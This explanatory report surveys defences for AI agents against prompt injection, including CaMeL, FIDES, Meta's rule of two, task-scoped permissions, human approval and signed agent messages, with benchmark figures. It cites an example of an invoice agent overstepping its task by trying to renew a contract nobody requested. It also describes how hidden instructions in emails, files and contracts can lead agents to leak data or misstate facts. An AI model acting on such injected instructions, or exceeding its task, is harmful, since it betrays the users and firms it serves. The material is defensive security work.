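1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

Nearly two-thirds of her answers would be marked secret, including some to which the secret passage contributed nothing. A colleague who used one of these answers in a report would have to mark the report secret too, and the assistant might later retrieve that report for someone else. Because the labels only rise, more and more harmless text becomes restricted to a few people.

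Someone with authority can lower a label after reading the document, but this takes time. The US military has trouble keeping up even without AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an Air Force notice that cited frequent over-classification, high error rates and a backlog of about 140 million pages of paper documents. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told the site that over-classified information may not reach organisations that need it, including allied forces in a coalition.

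In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a small trial of an AI-aided system for making classification decisions, to start within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. It could ease the backlog, but the exact checks would then depend on labels based on a model's judgement, which would sometimes be wrong. Wallin thought automation could reduce human mistakes but warned that it could also spread misclassified information faster.

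The highest-label rule can also set a label too low, since a summary of unclassified documents stays unclassified even if the documents together reveal a secret. DefenseScoop notes that faster declassification could make this worse, because an adversary would have more harmless-looking pieces to combine.

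## Limiting what an agent may do, 2025 to 2026

An assistant that searches only permitted files can still email their contents to the wrong person. Training has made models much better at ignoring instructions hidden in a client's email, but persistent attackers still succeed sometimes. Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that anything an agent can do at its user's request, it can also do by mistake or because of a prompt injection.

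Some designers therefore assume that the model can be misled, and put the permission check in ordinary software outside it. The model proposes an action, such as sending an email, and a separate program decides whether to carry it out by applying fixed rules that a cleverly worded message to the model cannot change.

### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The theft needs all three because the agent must read the attacker's hidden instruction, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

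Besides sending email, an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address or showing its user a link to click, since either can pass information to whoever runs the site. Companies have usually fixed leaks in their products by closing routes like these. They can't do the same for customers who assemble their own agents from different makers' tools, which a standard called the Model Context Protocol makes easy. One tool might read email, another open files and a third fetch web pages. A firm that reviewed each tool separately could approve all three and still create the dangerous combination.

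Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. An agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions such as deleting a file. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

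The surveyors' assistant has all three properties, and the firm could remove any one of them.

| What the firm removes | How the assistant would work | What the surveyors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads only text that the firm's own staff wrote | Summaries of clients' emails and contracts |
| Private data | It handles outside mail without access to the firm's files | Replies that draw on a client's job file |
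| Sending without approval | It drafts emails, and a surveyor checks and sends them | Time, and any work done while nobody is at a desk |

The last option would probably inconvenience the surveyors least, because they would usually want to read an email before it goes to a client. Meta's rule would also let the assistant send messages on its own to a list of trusted recipients, so it could still remind colleagues about site visits.

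An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. It might research damp treatments on the web, then lose its outside connections before it opens any client files. A hidden instruction from a web page could still be in its input, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

Meta's rule limits only the worst outcomes. A line hidden in a contract could still make the assistant misstate the terms to the surveyor who asked about them, and Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover false information in an agent's answers.

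### A plan made before the model reads the email

Under the rule of two, an unsupervised agent may have only two of the three properties at a time. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent have all three but controls how it combines them. Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, having seen "alarmingly little progress towards a robust solution" over the previous two and a half years.

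CaMeL uses two models, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how they divide the work. A planning model receives the user's request and never reads untrusted text. A reading model handles the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

Suppose a surveyor asks the assistant to find the site visit date that Mr Patel suggested in his latest email and send it to her colleague Dana.

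1. The planning model receives the request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: fetch Mr Patel's latest email, extract the date, look up Dana's address in the staff directory, and send her the date.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it with its source, Mr Patel, and its permitted readers, the staff on the project.
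3. The reading model extracts the date, 14 May. The interpreter gives the date the same tags as the email it came from.
4. The interpreter looks up Dana's address and tags it as coming from the staff directory.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the action and its tags against the firm's policy. The address comes from a trusted source and Dana may read the email, so the policy allows the message.

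If Mr Patel's email also contained a hidden instruction to send the salary spreadsheet to a stranger, the reading model might try to follow it. But the reading model can't open the spreadsheet, send anything or add a step to a plan that the planning model has already written.

A fixed plan is not enough by itself. If the surveyor had asked the assistant to send the date to the address given in the email, a hidden instruction could have supplied a different address, and the plan would have run exactly as written. The tags show that the address came from outside the firm, so the interpreter can block the message or, as TechSpot notes, ask the user to confirm it.

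CaMeL is better at protecting the agent's choice of actions than the accuracy of their contents. A hidden instruction could still make the reading model return the wrong date, and Dana would turn up on the wrong day.

The CaMeL team tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that the design solved 77 per cent of tasks "with provable security", compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The proof holds only if the firm has written the right policies and tagged its data correctly.

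### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design. Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, and blocks actions that would send the data where its labels forbid. FIDES applies the ideas of the Bell-LaPadula and Biba models to agents.

In FIDES, every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who may read both may read the result.

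The software checks two rules before it runs a tool. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule limits the harm from prompt injection but does not prevent it. A hijacked agent could still send a report, but only to people already allowed to read it.

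Under these rules, a simple agent that reads one outside email can't take a consequential action for the rest of the session, because its whole input then counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a named variable and showing the planning model only the name. The model can then output a command for the software to send the variable's contents to Dana, without the contents entering its input.

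Sometimes the planning model needs a fact from the hidden text before it can choose the next step. Suppose a surveyor asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and book the meeting if there is one. A separate model without tools reads the emails and answers only yes or no. That answer is one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so the firm's policy can let the planning model use it. The separate model then extracts the time and the names, and the software puts them into the calendar.

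Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful injections, after they corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
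| Ordinary agent with the rules | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without the rules | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with the rules | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The rules account for the perfect security score, since the ordinary agent also achieved it with them. They cut that agent's average task completion across the four areas from 84 to 42 per cent. FIDES recovered some of that loss, completing 50 per cent under the same rules. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

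The zero came from a test in which the researchers had marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, so the labels could not miss an attack. A company has to decide for itself which fields a stranger might control. The benchmark had also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the rules on. The researchers discounted such cases for reasons including that the rules permitted the action, or that the injection had changed only the wording of a text. The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so someone who could watch the order in which an agent used its tools might still infer a little about the secrets it had read.

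In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature.

### Blocked attacks and unfinished work

In November 2026 an independent test of CaMeL produced much worse figures for usefulness. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, each with one attack. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent low-cost OpenAI model, even without a defence. The researchers then had another model rewrite the 40 cases so that each injection stayed on the subject of the user's request and changed only the content of an action or answer. For example, an injection might make an assistant understate an invoice total.

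When Luna had no defence, 17.5 per cent of the rewritten attacks succeeded against it. The table compares CaMeL with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions before the agent reads the text. The last column gives the share of user tasks the agent completed while under attack.

| Model | Defence | Attack success rate, by case | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
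| GPT-5.6 Luna | CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 25% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CaMeL | 2.5% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PromptArmor | 5% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 45% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | CaMeL | 5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | PromptArmor | 12.5% | 75% |

CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate on all three models, but the samples are small. With 40 cases, 2.5 per cent is one successful attack and 7.5 per cent is three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in tasks completed on Luna, 11 against 36, is much too large to be due to chance. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini are old models, and the researchers ran each case on them only once.

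Nobody adapted the attacks to a particular defence either. This probably inflates PromptArmor's results more than CaMeL's, because an attacker can try to fool PromptArmor's filtering model. A firm that mainly receives clumsy attacks might still reasonably prefer PromptArmor on these figures.

CaMeL had solved 77 per cent of tasks in its own test, and other studies help to explain the gap. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7. The model usually wrote a valid program that fetched the right information but stopped before doing what the user had asked. Both the attacks and the tasks failed in these runs, and an agent that did nothing would also get a perfect security score.

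One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that reasonable performance required adding a full description of each tool's output format, as the original CaMeL tests also did. The paper describes this as a modest job that a company does once for each set of tools.

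Usefulness under CaMeL also depends on how well the model writes such programs. *CapLite* (2026) tested 15 small models under attack. On average they completed 27.2 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 50.2 per cent with no defence. CapLite, a simpler design in which the model does not write code, averaged 29.0 per cent, but CaMeL beat it by 12 to 14 points on two models that wrote CaMeL's programs reliably. Models may therefore regain some of the lost usefulness as they improve, though Luna's result shows that a newer model doesn't guarantee this.

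### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Better models can't recover all of the lost usefulness, because the design itself causes some of the loss. For example, if a surveyor tells the assistant to deal with whatever clients asked for this morning, the right actions depend on emails that the planning model is not allowed to read.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on the data the agent finds. The sequence depended on the data in 5 per cent of the office tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks, but in about 43 per cent of the messaging tasks and 44 per cent of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked the resulting payments, as its designers intended, because the software can't distinguish a file the user wants the agent to follow from one an attacker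 planted.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs restrict agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers acknowledge this limit and consider the trade-off worthwhile.

Critics of strict designs can argue that companies buy agents for open-ended work, since ordinary software already handles fixed procedures. This is a serious objection to using CaMeL or FIDES for everything. It is weaker for routine office work, where the agent could have planned 95 per cent of the benchmark's tasks in advance. However, researchers wrote those tasks, and real requests may be messier.

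FIDES partly avoids the problem by letting the model that reads the emails choose only from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the message or sending an out-of-office reply. The surveyors' assistant could handle much of the morning's email this way. An attacker could still trigger the wrong action from the list, but no action outside it.

### Permissions for one task at a time

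Least privilege is the old security principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) shows why an agent's permissions should depend on its current task as well as its general job. In its example, which involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices finds that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the firm to a new contract.

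OpenAI recommends giving an agent a credential that expires soon and works only for a particular resource and action. The agent would need a new grant for anything more sensitive. These credentials resemble the capabilities that Hardy recommended, because the permission comes with the task instead of belonging permanently to the program. The company should also keep credentials out of the model's input so a misled model can't reveal them.

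An agent should also have its own identity. If the surveyors' assistant used an employee's login, the mail server would record the assistant's messages as hers. If the assistant had a separate identity linked to the employee and the task, the firm could find out who asked for an action and which agent carried it out, and could suspend the agent without locking the employee out of her email.

A separate identity must not become another service account that can open everything. If *U* is the set of actions the user may take, *A* the set the agent may ever take and *T* the set the task requires, a safe rule is

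permitted actions = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*.

The hard part is specifying *T* narrowly enough. Aljumaily and colleagues compared four programs that check an agent's actions, using 33 variants of attacks that would have caused harm. A list of allowed tools would have let through 27 of the variants. Simple checks on the details of each action, such as the recipient or file name, would have let through 18, and more careful checks would have let through 6. Permissions tied to the task would have let through one.

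The task-based check was also tested with two small open-weight models, over 156 attack episodes each. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64 and 84 per cent of episodes, and the check let it through in 1.3 and 7.7 per cent of episodes, respectively. With a good check, even an easily misled model can be fairly safe, though these attacks were fixed in advance and the models were far weaker than current ones.

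### Official guidance

Public bodies and industry groups are still adapting older security advice to agents. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation have an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and the centre has published an analysis of the responses it received on agent security. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has issued a 2026 list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. Its separate list for language-model applications includes "excessive agency", which broadly means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its work requires.

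OpenAI bases its advice on these documents and on NIST's older "zero trust" architecture, under which a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside a company's network. The guide also cites a proposed method for agents to prove their identity and obtain permissions. In August 2026 this was still a draft by individual engineers, not an internet standard. A firm can therefore find broad agreement on principles such as least privilege, but has to work out many of the technical details itself.

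### Approval and fatigue

Meta, OpenAI and many others recommend that a person approve an agent's riskiest actions. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, advises setting the threshold for approval by how much damage an action could do, regardless of the confidence the model expresses. Approval can also come too late. OpenAI notes that if an agent has already read a sensitive record, the record might still leak by another route even if a person stops the agent from sending a message.

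People stop paying attention when a program asks for their approval too often. Even a reviewer who consistently caught 90 per cent of harmful requests, with each decision independent, would have a 90 per cent chance of approving at least one of 22 such requests, and the chance would be higher for a reviewer who grew tired.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a human reviewer whose accuracy started at 90 per cent and fell as requests accumulated. When human approval was the only protection, a fully hijacked agent that kept asking always eventually got a severe action approved. Even a reviewer who never tired failed 92.6 per cent of the time. An automatic limit on the number of requests per task restored some protection.

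Approval helped more when it came after a task-based check. The benefit came from reviewing ordinary actions, such as sending an email, after the agent had read untrusted text. This reduced successful attacks by a hijacked model from 23.1 to 8.7 per cent of episodes and required 0.57 approval requests per harmless task. Reviewing only the most dangerous actions added nothing, because the check had already blocked them. No real people took part, so the results depend on the researchers' assumptions about attention. The simulation still gives a good reason to use labels like those in FIDES to decide when to ask for approval.

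### Signed messages between agents

Some companies divide work among several agents, and one misled agent can mislead the others. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested this on six agents that analysed financial documents. It used 50 attack texts for each of 14 routes and reported the highest success rate among three older models.

One defence adds a cryptographic signature and a record of contributors to every message between agents, and the receiving agent rejects unsigned messages. Attacks passed between agents fell from 31 to 2.8 per cent, but attacks through documents and other tool outputs stayed at 43 per cent because signatures don't protect against text from outside the system.

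A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but an agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction can still sign a misleading report. The record of contributors might help the receiver to spot this, but the results do not separate its effect from that of the signature.

Paul and Nandy also restricted each agent to the tools for its role, using software that the models could not override. For example, an agent that retrieved documents could not run code. This stopped every attempt in their tests to use a forbidden tool. They report that all their defences together, including filters and monitoring, reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. However, their figures for each category of attack imply an overall rate of about 3.2 per cent, so the exact figure is uncertain. They did not test attackers who adapted to the defences.

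### Secrets the model has already learned

A check on an agent's actions can control which files it opens and where it sends them, but it can't remove a secret from the model's weights. In March 2026, Villa, Kohno and colleagues argued in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that keeping all training data confidential conflicts with having a useful model.

They measure usefulness by "completeness". A system is *p*-complete if, when nobody has tampered with it, its answers meet the designer's requirements with probability at least *p*. They define confidentiality through a game in which an attacker proposes two versions of a training set that differ in one record, the developer trains a model on one of them without revealing which, and the attacker examines the model and guesses. The model keeps its data confidential if no attacker with realistic computing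 power can do noticeably better than chance.

Their example is a model that learns from labelled pictures to tell cats from dogs. If the model meets this definition, changing the label on one picture makes no detectable difference to it. Changing all the labels, one at a time, would then still leave the model practically the same, so it can't have learned from them which animals are cats.

The conflict arises because, under the definition, no single record can have a noticeable influence. Differential privacy with a moderate ε allows each record a small influence, which was enough for VaultGemma to learn a good deal. The result rules out perfect secrecy for every training record, but not the limited protection that developers use in practice.

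Villa and colleagues agree that protecting every record is excessive and suggest three alternatives. A developer can treat confidential records differently during training, remove them before training, or block answers that would reveal them. Removing them fits well with keeping secrets in a searchable library outside the model. All three require someone to identify the confidential information first, which Villa and colleagues describe as another classification problem for AI.
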